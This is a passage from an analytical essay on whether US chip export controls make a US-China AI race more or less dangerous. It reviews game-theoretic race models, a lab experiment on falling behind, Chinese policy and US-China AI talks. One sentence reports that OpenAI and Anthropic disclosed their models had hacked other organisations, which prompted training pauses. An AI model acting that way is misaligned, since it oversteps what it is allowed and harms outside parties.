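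They also find a problem with the argument that delay helps by giving safety researchers time. States may deploy a technology sooner once it becomes somewhat safer. In an example with enmity at 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful version immediately if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Between 17% and 20% the laggard waits, and above 20% the leader waits too. Research that cut the risk of an attempt from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Once the states are deploying anyway, further safety improvements lower the risk. On this view, a delay is most useful if it lasts long enough for large safety improvements.

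### Luck and secrecy

In a real race the more capable side sometimes loses. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, keep most of Armstrong and colleagues' model but add luck. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, the chance that state 1 beats state 2 is

P(1 wins) = exp(m × k₁) ÷ [exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)]

The number m measures decisiveness, or how much a small advantage matters. At m = 0, the race is a coin toss. If two states are equally capable and careful, and one then cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52.5% when m is 1, but to 88% when m is 20. States therefore have much more reason to cut safety in a decisive race, and such races are usually more dangerous.

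A chip control reduces the rival's capability in this model too, but how much that matters depends on m, which measures how decisive the race is. If the race is mostly luck, neither side has much reason to cut corners, and the control makes little difference to safety. If the race is very decisive, the result approaches that of the original model, and a wide lead that both sides know about makes the leader more careful. Nobody knows how decisive the AI race is. If AI begins to speed up AI research, a lead of a few months could settle the outcome, and m would be high. If followers can keep catching up by training on the leader's outputs, m is probably lower.

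Controls can also affect what each side knows. When Chinese companies could buy chips openly, sales figures gave a fair idea of how many they had. Now much of their compute is smuggled or rented, and outsiders can estimate it only roughly. In the model, rivals that learn they are far apart take fewer risks, while those that learn they are close cut corners to gain a small advantage. In one set of simulations, with enmity at 0.9, secrecy is more dangerous than openness when m is below about 6 and less dangerous above that. By hiding China's compute, the controls may therefore make a moderately decisive race more dangerous and a very decisive one less so.

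Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the late 1950s to illustrate the harm of secrecy. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, so the United States, thinking it was behind, hurried to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four, against 40 American ones.

In another version of the model, the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Both states then take less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. When one state is less worried about a disaster than the other, the more cautious state lowers its own safety in response. This gives some support to holding back a careless rival, provided the control slows it without making it more careless.

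### Trading knowledge for restraint

In the models so far, the leader can only race or hold its rival back. It might instead offer the rival something in return for staying out of the race. In *The IAEA Solution*, another preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) work out when both sides would keep such a bargain without anyone to enforce it.

In the model, research brings discoveries that are useful immediately. One of them will eventually be "transformative AI", and the state that makes it wins the race. Research also sometimes causes failures that harm both states. Under the bargain, the leader shares an older discovery each time it makes a new one, and the laggard does no research of its own. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

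Sharing knowledge can persuade the laggard to leave the race when paying it would not. If the leader only paid, it would pull further ahead until the laggard was no longer a threat, and then it could stop paying. The laggard would foresee this and refuse the money. Sharing knowledge keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can always threaten to rejoin the race.

The bargain works only for certain gaps. In a worked example, where the draft measures the gap in discoveries, the two sides behave as follows:

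| Gap | Laggard | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prefers to race, since it may well win | Would share | Race |
| 2 | Would stop | Would share | Bargain |
| 3 or more | Would stop | Prefers to race, since it will probably win | Race |

This example assumes that losing the race is very bad. If it is only a quarter as bad, the bargain fails whatever the gap between leader and laggard, because the leader has too little to fear from a race. If everyday AI discoveries bring little benefit, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up even without a bargain.

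Stafford and Trager treat not imposing export controls as a way of sharing technology. A control therefore withholds something the leader could have traded, and it also widens the gap between the leader and the rival. Its effect depends on the initial gap. Widening the gap from one discovery to two makes a bargain possible, while widening it from two to three removes the leader's interest in one. A control could therefore prevent a bargain by leaving the rival so weak that the leader sees no need to trade technology for its restraint.

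The laggard in this model can enjoy the shared discoveries without doing research, but if it received chips instead, it could use them to train a competing AI model. Renting it chips in a data center that someone else can inspect would come closer to what the model describes, as would selling it chips suited mainly to running finished AI models. Inspection would help, though Stafford and Trager find cases in which the bargain holds even when the leader cannot see whether the laggard is secretly doing research.

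### When would both sides slow down?

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) presents the most recent of these models and uses it to study whether rivals might slow down without any trade. Two firms each choose how fast to advance, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises at a fixed speed g that is less than 1. There is no risk while the leading firm is at or below the threshold. Once the leader passes it, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can strike at any time, and the danger generally grows as the leader gets further above the threshold. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at a lower rate β as its rival's rises.

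The paper compares two ways of behaving. In "racing", both firms always go at full speed. In "pacing", a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may stop and wait. Once the two are level and safety has caught up, both advance at speed g. Pacing is not unconditional, because firms that are too far above the threshold race on. Let h be the effective hazard, the constant rate of danger that would make racing as costly as it is with the actual, changing danger. Then:

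- If h is below (1 − g) × (α − β), racing is an equilibrium and the firms cannot sustain lasting pacing.
- If h is between (1 − g) × (α − β) and (1 − g) × α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If h is above (1 − g) × α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

When both firms race, each gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's, so racing adds only (1 − g) × (α − β) to the growth of its profits compared with pacing. This is the lower cutoff, and if the hazard exceeds it, both firms would be better off if both paced. But a leader whose rival races regardless gives up (1 − g) × α in growth by slowing down, so it will slow down alone only if the hazard exceeds this higher cutoff. Between the two cutoffs, each firm does what it expects the other to do.

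With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, for example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, the firms might race or pace, depending on their expectations. If safety research moves faster (g = 0.9), the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and the firms would not race at the same hazard.

Rivalry works differently here than in the earlier models. A larger β means that each firm suffers more from the other's progress. This lowers the first cutoff and makes pacing possible at smaller hazards, because firms that hurt each other more gain less by racing together. The model has no finish line, so neither firm can win once and for all, and each can respond to the other indefinitely.

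Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but their model gives both firms the same top speed, whereas a chip control would lower the follower's. The model could be extended by assuming that the control leaves the follower advancing at a fixed slow speed whatever the leader does, and that the hazard above the threshold is constant. This would remove the threat that made restraint worthwhile, so the leader would compare the hazard only with the growth it would give up by slowing down, (1 − g) × α. If that cutoff were 1 and the hazard were 0.9, the leader would race, although two evenly matched firms could have agreed to pace.

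In this model, a large lead also lets a firm reduce the danger by slowing down alone, at least until its rival catches up. If two firms are level, one slowing down alone does not reduce the danger, because the other keeps racing and becomes the leader. The effect of an export control therefore depends on why the leader would slow down. If the leader fears the disaster enough to slow down alone, a longer lead gives it more time to do so. If it would slow down only to keep its rival from racing, holding the rival back makes the leader less careful.

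Secrecy makes pacing harder. If each firm sees the other's progress only after a lag L, one could race in secret and build a lead of L × (1 − g) before the other noticed. For part of the middle range of hazards, the firms can sustain pacing only if L is short enough. A control that pushes a rival's compute into hidden data centers may lengthen this lag, even as it slows the rival.

Trust matters more in an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Two firms advance at the same speed until they stop for good, and each suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. If it is moderate, they may either stop immediately or race to disaster. If it is high, two rational firms will very rarely race forever. An export control would not change either firm's speed in this model, but it would lower trust if Beijing took it as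 a sign that Washington would never stop.

### An experiment on falling behind

Several of these models depend on how people behave when they fall behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested this with online volunteers, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won a prize.

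A winner who had chosen Unsafe risked losing all their earnings from the game. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 90% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 45% chance of losing their earnings.

The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected players who were more willing to gamble in a separate test to choose Unsafe more often, but those players did not.

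The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that players tended to respond to an Unsafe move with one of their own. Among players who were level with their rival and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe. That result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis left out each player's first move. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimates suggest that players who were further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Players also got ahead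 or fell behind through their own choices, so the data cannot show that their position caused their next choice.

The experiment did not test the effect of holding a rival back, because it had no handicap that would correspond to an export control, such as making one player start two steps behind or move more slowly. Players who cut corners also risked only their own earnings. If a mistake would hurt everyone, people might be more careful, or they might be less careful because others would share the loss.

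Even so, the tendency to copy a rival's Unsafe moves suggests that a control could make both sides less safe if it led the laggard to cut corners and the leader followed. If the control instead gave the leader enough confidence to play Safe, the laggard might do the same.

### What the models leave out

In a plain-language summary of their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager advise readers not to rely too heavily on any single model, including their own. All the models simplify the contest between the United States and China, and some of what they omit could reverse their results.

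Most of these models treat each country as a single player, but several American companies compete closely with one another. This matters in Armstrong and colleagues' model because the leader's safety depends on its nearest rival. Suppose the leading American company is 0.1 ahead of another American company and 0.2 ahead of a Chinese one, and that enmity is 1 between all of them. The leader's safety level can then be only 0.1, and pushing the Chinese company further back does not raise it.

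The control helps if the American companies are less hostile to each other. If their enmity is 0.2, the American rival would allow the leader a safety level of 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5, while the Chinese rival allows only 0.2 ÷ 1 = 0.2. Holding the Chinese company back until it trails by 0.5 raises the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.5. Delaying it further has no effect, because the other American company then limits the leader's safety. The benefit of a chip control therefore depends partly on whether American companies would use a longer lead over China to be careful or to compete with each other.

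The models also leave out domestic chip production. They treat the rival's capability as given, or let it grow in a way that a control would not affect. But the controls have encouraged Chinese companies to invest in their own supply, so a control that widens the gap in 2027 might make it narrower in the 2030s than it would otherwise have been. The gap that matters is the one when dangerous systems arrive. Domestic chips could also turn a hopeless laggard into a capable one. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a capable laggard is the most dangerous kind if it is hostile enough.

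The laggard in these models can respond only by changing its own speed, research or precautions. A real government can also retaliate, for example by withholding materials that the leader needs, stealing its models or sabotaging its data centers. Retaliation could cancel part of the lead that the control created. It could also make the leader more cautious, since even a rival with few chips could punish it for racing. But the threat of retaliation would bring the two countries closer to open conflict.

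## Have the controls made the two countries race harder?

Critics of the controls say they helped start the race that Washington hoped to win. They argue that by cutting China off from advanced chips, Washington signaled that it expected AI to decide which country held power. In their account, Chinese leaders then gave AI more money and urgency than they otherwise would have, Chinese developers felt that urgency and tested less, and American developers also tested less when they saw China gaining. Any of these steps could be wrong. In particular, a government can respond to a chip embargo by building chip factories without rushing to build superintelligence, and it is mainly the rush that makes an accident more likely.

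### What Washington told Beijing

In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, the technology analyst Paul Triolo argues that American policymakers imposed the controls because they believed the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, would gain a decisive advantage over all others. He says fear of the other side's advantage is now turning the idea of an arms race into a "self-fulfilling prophecy".

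The published reasons for the first export rule did not mention AGI, but American officials and advisers have since described AI as a race the United States must win. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). The paper also quotes President Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In April 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "if we don't win in AI, then it's game over" (Miami Herald, *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*).

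Chinese officials could therefore have learned Washington's view of AI from speeches alone. The controls were probably more convincing than speeches because they made American companies give up a large market. But Washington has weakened that message by loosening the controls. Rendall and colleagues take the decision to allow H200 sales as a sign that the US government has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race.

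Triolo's own account also leaves a gap in the argument. He wrote in 2025 that Beijing officials certainly knew about the American idea of a decisive advantage but had probably not thought through what it implied. If so, more than two years of controls had not yet led them to race for AGI.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and Chinese leaders do not talk in public as if they were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who calls the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". As contrary evidence, they cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people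 in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

Public statements are weak evidence, since a government that was racing might not say so. The point about technology controls is also less true now that Beijing has proposed its own AI export controls.

Beijing's treatment of American chips is better evidence, since it allowed in few of the H200s that Washington had approved. A government that expected superintelligence within a few years and badly wanted to build it first would have taken them all. Beijing gave up compute that China's best laboratories wanted, apparently in part to protect chipmakers that may not be competitive until the 2030s. That looks like preparation for a long industrial contest. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) similarly argues that talk of a single race is too simple because the two countries have different goals. The United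 States leads in large models and software agents, and China in physical applications of AI.

Chinese companies may be in a hurry even if their government is not. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, describes two races, one between the countries and another among the laboratories within each. Moonshot has strong commercial reasons to release a model before Alibaba does, whatever Beijing thinks about superintelligence.

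China could still start racing later. Rendall and colleagues warn that Beijing may feel compelled to join in if the American story of a race takes hold. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology entrepreneur who has written with Triolo, is more optimistic. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he rejects the common belief that China would press on if the United States slowed down. Neither prediction has been tested, because the United States has not slowed down.

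### What changed in Chinese policy after 2022

The Chinese government wanted to lead in AI long before the controls. In July 2017 it published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

The clearest increase in state spending since 2022 has been on chips. The third phase of the national chip fund has 344 billion yuan. If it had grown by 47%, as the second phase did, it would have had about 300 billion. The extra 44 billion yuan, or roughly $6 billion to spend over several years, is a very rough estimate of what the controls might have added. The estimate relies on a single earlier increase, which came after Washington had already put Huawei on the Entity List. It also leaves out the other ways the Chinese state supports chipmakers.

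There is less evidence that the controls drew state money into frontier AI itself. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Chinese laboratories, particularly start-ups, have far less access to capital than their American rivals. If Beijing had responded to the controls with a crash programme to build AGI, China's leading laboratories would probably be better funded.

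The timing of any change is hard to interpret because ChatGPT appeared so soon after the first rule. But the two should have had different effects. ChatGPT gave companies and governments everywhere a reason to invest in language models, while the controls gave China in particular a reason to replace foreign chips. Europe, which faced no similar embargo, offers a rough comparison. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) notes that in April 2025 the European Commission published its own plan to become a global leader in AI. China would probably have become enthusiastic about language models after ChatGPT with or without the controls.

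Beijing's pressure on companies since 2022 to buy home-grown chips is harder to explain that way. Brookings finds that Chinese policymakers now have an incentive to "double down" on a fully self-reliant chip supply chain. So the controls probably explain much of the urgency of China's chip policy, but only a little of the speed at which Chinese companies develop models. The urgency of the chip policy could still matter for catastrophic risk in the 2030s, when more chips would let Chinese developers go faster if they chose to.

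### Did AI safety researchers help to create the controls?

Some of the people who first proposed restricting chips were worried about AI safety, and critics find it ironic that their idea may have fed a race. The Cairo Review's essay traces the controls to compute governance (controlling AI development by controlling the hardware) and to a wider interest among American policymakers in technological chokepoints. Researchers on AI alignment (making AI do what people intend) helped to popularise compute governance. According to Triolo, it began as a way to prevent misuse by anyone and turned into a policy aimed at China in 2021 and 2022.

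He also traces who funded the case for the controls and who went on to work on them. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), was a major funder of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank. CSET promoted the chokepoint idea, and several of its former staff then worked on the controls in the White House and the Commerce Department. The public record supports this part of his account. Saif Khan, who had argued for chip controls at CSET, joined the National Security Council in 2021. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, urged Congress in 2020 to work with allies to restrict chipmaking tools, and later held senior White House posts.

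The idea's history is more complicated than Triolo suggests. He credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with indirectly seeding it, but in a footnote he quotes Bostrom as thinking that a small group was more likely to get far ahead through an algorithmic breakthrough than by controlling most of the world's computing power. Safety researchers were also divided. CSET published work that countered exaggerated fears of Chinese AI, and some people in effective altruism opposed the controls because they expected them to feed an arms race.

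It is also hard to know how much difference these researchers made. The US government had cut Huawei off from TSMC before most of them took office, and many officials with no interest in AI safety wanted to hold back Chinese technology. Those officials might well have restricted AI chips without the researchers, but perhaps later or less thoroughly. Safety researchers therefore share responsibility for the controls, whatever their effects, but the government was already willing to compete with China.

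Anthropic is the company that lobbies most visibly for the controls and the one best known for warning about AI, which may affect how people in China hear those warnings. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate on Anthropic's behalf, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic urged democracies not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Because Anthropic also sells AI models, a Chinese reader may reasonably wonder whether it supports the controls to make the world safer or to weaken its competitors.

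China's state broadcaster, CCTV, has made that suspicion public. Around the start of September 2026, it published a post that attacked Anthropic by name and that observers widely took as Beijing's terms for AI talks. CCTV wanted both governments to separate real security threats from "what is merely technological competition", according to the Center for American Progress. It also asked whether Washington should investigate its own companies before asking China to restrict model releases.

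If Chinese developers see safety warnings as an excuse for holding them back, they may be less careful, even if the controls don't lead to more funding or official pressure. One broadcaster's post is not enough to show that this has happened. In July 2026, Xi Jinping publicly called for AI to remain "always under human control", which suggests that it has not happened among China's top leaders.

### Has the American lead made anyone more careful?

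Supporters of the controls think that a country with a comfortable lead can slow down, which is their answer to the charge that the controls feed a race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of its lead to do extra safety work at the critical moment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes a similar view in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well.

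According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei also argues that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He therefore wants to cooperate with China on safety but keep the export controls. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, so using the whole lead would give democracies 30% to 60% of the time he hopes for.

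Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States' lead is long enough for reasonable precautions. Eli Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any lead the United States has. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, he writes that he would rather pause American AI research soon and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that failed, he would support efforts to slow China down.

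Even if the United States has room to slow down, it may not use it. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would care about safety, whereas the Trump administration seeks "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people want. Bessent's remarks support their objection. In a clip played on the Brookings podcast *The Beijing Brief* (2026), he described China as "trailing substantially" and said the United States wanted to keep its lead. On September 8, 2026, he rejected a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

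In other words, Bessent thought the United States was well ahead and still saw no room to stop. Slowing down for caution shrinks the lead, so if the goal is to keep the lead, every month of caution counts as a loss, however far behind China is. The Center for American Progress reads him more hopefully, as someone who might accept a pause if China joined it, but caution would then depend on an agreement with China and not on the size of the lead.

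The US government and American companies did become more cautious in 2026. The Trump administration quietly created what amounts to a licensing system for frontier models, and had OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after disclosing in July that their models had hacked other organisations. Alarm at what the models had done is a better explanation for this caution than a growing American lead, because the lead shrank in July, when Kimi K3 brought China closer to the frontier.

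Anthropic's latest delay is better evidence that a lead can make developers more cautious. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company put off its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to allow time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment work. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision. Six weeks is about a fifth of the average American lead over China.

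However, Amodei judged how much ground the delay would lose by comparing Anthropic with other American companies, which he said were rarely more than a few months apart. China's position may have made the delay acceptable to him, since he insists in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But Anthropic's American rivals were the most likely to overtake it in those six weeks, and export controls don't slow them down. The delay also had little effect, because Anthropic's other research continued. Lifland estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. He expects a larger effect from Anthropic's experiment of waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. If the company kept this up as AI took over more of its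 research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later.

American politicians and companies also use the fear of China to argue against safety rules. Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up oversight to win. In May 2025, for example, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters said the United States needed the ban to avoid losing to China, but it never became law. There is little evidence that the chip controls caused this resistance to regulation, although they draw on the same fear and also treat China as a rival that Washington must beat. It is possible to support one without the other. Amodei wants strict chip controls and strict safety laws, while the Trump administration has loosened the chip controls and resisted many safety laws. American companies would also be racing one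 another without the controls.

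## Do the controls destroy trust or create leverage?

The controls may have done little to speed up the race so far, but they could still affect whether the two countries agree to slow it down. Critics think the controls destroy the trust an agreement would need. Supporters think they create leverage, because China would have more reason to agree to end the race if it were losing.

### An argument about how to get a pause

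In 2026, after the US government decided to let China buy the H200, two people argued online about whether that decision made an international pause in AI development more likely. One, a critic of the controls, thought superintelligence built before about 2050 would probably go badly whichever country built it. On that view, an American victory is worth little, and the best hope is for both countries to stop until someone works out how to proceed. The critic therefore wanted the US government to avoid hostile acts towards China, especially in AI.

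The other, who works on export control policy, answered that a pause needs leverage. If China had as much compute as the United States, it would be well placed to race and would have no reason to stop. It would agree to a pause only if it would otherwise lose the race. The specialist argued that countries give up weapons as part of a treaty, not before it. The controls had also already done diplomatic damage, so lifting them would give up the United States' advantage without restoring trust.

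The critic accepted that leverage could help, but thought the United States already had plenty as the world's dominant power, while Chinese trust was scarce. The critic also doubted that China would sign an agreement that left it behind. That leaves two likely outcomes, a continuing race or the same limit on both countries' AI capabilities. Since China is behind, an equal limit would require the United States to stop and let China catch up, which would mean giving up a larger lead if the controls had widened it.

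They also disagreed about how hostile the controls are. The specialist compared them to limits on selling fighter jets or rocket parts, which countries routinely impose on one another. The critic thought that AI chips were more like steel or oil, which armies and civilians both need, and that governments normally cut off such goods only from outcasts such as Russia.

Another participant doubted that easing the controls would do much to bring about an agreement. They said easing would make things worse if no agreement came and the world had to rely on an American lead to buy time for safety work. The critic conceded that risk but feared that the controls would spoil any later negotiation.

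### Both governments have to sign

A small calculation shows how the critic and the specialist could both be right. Suppose each country values winning the race without a disaster at 1, and values losing or a disaster at 0. An agreement that both sides keep is worth 0.6, and one that the other side breaks is worth 0. A country then prefers the agreement to the race if

q × 0.6 > w × (1 − d)

where q is how likely it thinks the other side is to keep its word, w is its own chance of winning, and d is the chance that the race ends in disaster. Dividing the right-hand side by 0.6 gives the amount of trust a country needs before it will sign:

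| US chance of winning | Risk of disaster | Trust China needs | Trust the US needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 67% | 67% |
| 75% | 20% | 33% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 42% | 42% |
| 75% | 50% | 21% | 63% |

Controls that raise the American chance of winning from 50% to 75% halve the trust China needs to sign, which is the specialist's point. If they also lower China's trust in Washington from 60% to 40%, China still becomes willing to sign. But if they lower it to 30%, China refuses, as it would have without the controls.

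Meanwhile, the United States has become much harder to satisfy. With a 20% risk of disaster and a 75% chance of winning, it has nothing to gain from signing, even if it is certain that China would keep its word. The leader in Stafford and Trager's bargaining model also loses interest in a deal once it is far enough ahead. The specialist explains why China might sign but assumes that the United States is willing. A greater fear of disaster would make both countries more willing, and in this example it would affect American willingness more than any change in Chinese attitudes would.

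The numbers are invented, and trust here means only an expectation that the other side will comply. Inspections could raise that expectation even between governments that dislike each other. Center for American Progress argues that talks on slowing AI require both governments to see the danger, but not to trust each other. Edelman, who takes part in unofficial talks that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run for seven years, similarly said on a Brookings podcast that the dialogue rests on mutual interest. A Chinese counterpart, Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, also thinks practical cooperation can exist alongside competition. So the critic probably overstates how much goodwill a pause would need, at least if each side could check on the other.

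### Would China accept a lower ceiling?

The critic's evidence that China would not accept second place in AI is mostly historical. Chinese leaders teach that foreign powers exploited the country for a century because it was technologically backward, and they have built much of their legitimacy on catching up. They have also watched China go from far behind to the frontier in many industries since 1990, so they have little reason to see a lag in AI as permanent.

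Official statements in 2026 fit this. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that a relationship of "reciprocity" meant that neither country stood above the other, and that "fairness" ruled out seeking "unilateral absolute advantage" (Xinhua, China's state news agency, *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*, 2026). Wang was describing relations in general and did not mention a limit on AI. The state broadcaster came closer to that subject in its post attacking Anthropic. According to the Center for American Progress, the broadcaster insisted that any rules must apply equally to American companies and raised the possibility of joint testing of capabilities that could cause serious harm.

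It is safer to assume, as the critic does, that Beijing would not accept a permanently lower limit. Diplomats usually call for equality in public, and some settle for less in private, but nobody has pointed to a sign that Beijing would.

A large lead need not make every agreement harder, because a leader can accept rules that preserve its lead more easily than rules that remove it. In 1963, when the United States had many more warheads than the Soviet Union, it signed a treaty that banned most nuclear tests but left that advantage intact. The two countries froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers only in 1972, when the Soviet Union had more land-based ones than the United States. These two cases are at least consistent with the critic's suggestion that such limits had to wait for the Soviet Union to catch up.

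If the United States and China agreed to go no further than the best American model of the day, Chinese developers could close the American lead in about seven months, judging by their average lag. The United States would give up more by agreeing if the lag were two years. Agreements to test models in similar ways, or to warn each other of accidents, require the leader to give up almost nothing and don't become harder to reach as the lead grows.

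### Have the controls already done their damage?

The specialist's claim that the diplomatic damage has already been done is partly right. Washington can't take back the message it sent in 2022, but it has repeatedly added restrictions since then, most recently on rented chips, and each gives Beijing a new complaint. The existing controls may have already done their damage, but new ones would add to it, so the argument supports leaving the controls in place better than it supports tightening them.

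The critic replied that trust partly recovers when a government reverses a hostile act. For instance, share prices fell when President Trump announced sweeping tariffs in 2025 and partly recovered when he withdrew some of them. China and the United States went from fighting each other in Korea in the 1950s to normal trade relations in 2000. Neither example strongly supports the critic's claim. Investors can change their minds in an afternoon, whereas Chinese companies have spent years working to replace American chips, and the recovery after the Korean War took half a century.

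The January 2026 decision on H200 sales is a more direct test, though a poor one. Four months later, during Trump's visit to Beijing, the two governments agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, according to *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper. This could be a sign of returning trust, but the countries were also extending a trade truce at the time, and Beijing let in few of the chips. Lifting the controls would probably regain some trust, but slowly, and less if Washington could restore them at any moment.

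### Would Washington trade the controls away?

Leverage is useful only if Washington is willing to give up the controls for something. It has shown that it is, but so far it has not received safety commitments in exchange. In November 2025, China promised to drop its export controls on rare earths and stop retaliating against American chip companies, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). In return, Washington suspended for a year a rule that would have extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by those already on it. It later approved sales of the H200 chip to China in return for a share of the revenue.

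The rare-earth deal also weakens the critic's claim that the United States has more leverage than it needs. China controls materials that American industry needs, and it used them to win relief from an export control. In a negotiation over AI, American chip controls might only offset Chinese mineral controls.

The critic pointed out that the Biden administration had no plan to agree to a pause when it imposed the controls, and that the Trump administration has even less interest in one. After the leaders met in November 2026, Bessent again said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, this time as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne. Congress may also limit what a president can offer. Chatham House describes lawmakers pushing to tighten the controls while Trump loosened them, and complains that this inconsistency makes it hard even for allies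 to plan. Beijing would find it even harder to rely on a promise of relief from the controls.

The best version of the specialist's case is that American policy could change after a serious accident or under another president, and the United States could then trade away any controls still in force. The present government does not want to start such a negotiation, so the controls' value as leverage depends on how likely a future one is and whether it happens before China can do without American chips.

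### From Geneva to Washington

In November 2023, a month after Washington tightened the chip rules, the United States and China agreed to hold official talks on AI. They met in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest.

The delegations were badly matched. The American one consisted of technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra, then a White House official, while the Chinese one included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done, while the US wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. China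 used the meeting to protest against American restrictions on its AI industry, so the controls hindered the talks, but they were one of several problems.

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the later meetings, describes this as the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached. Washington restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory within weeks, but the statement stood. The Geneva channel did not survive the change of American government in 2025. The Asia Society attributes this mainly to how Washington had staffed the channel. Xiao notes that the two countries then went more than two years without official AI talks. The change of president explains that gap better than the controls do.

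Talks resumed in September 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports China's commerce ministry as saying that the first dialogue took place within the two countries' regular trade consultations. American officials worried that a Chinese model would soon match Mythos, Anthropic's model with strong hacking skills, and wanted to complain about Chinese developers copying American models, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Bessent led the talks for the United States. In the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, Paul Triolo said he expected the first meeting to settle little beyond basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

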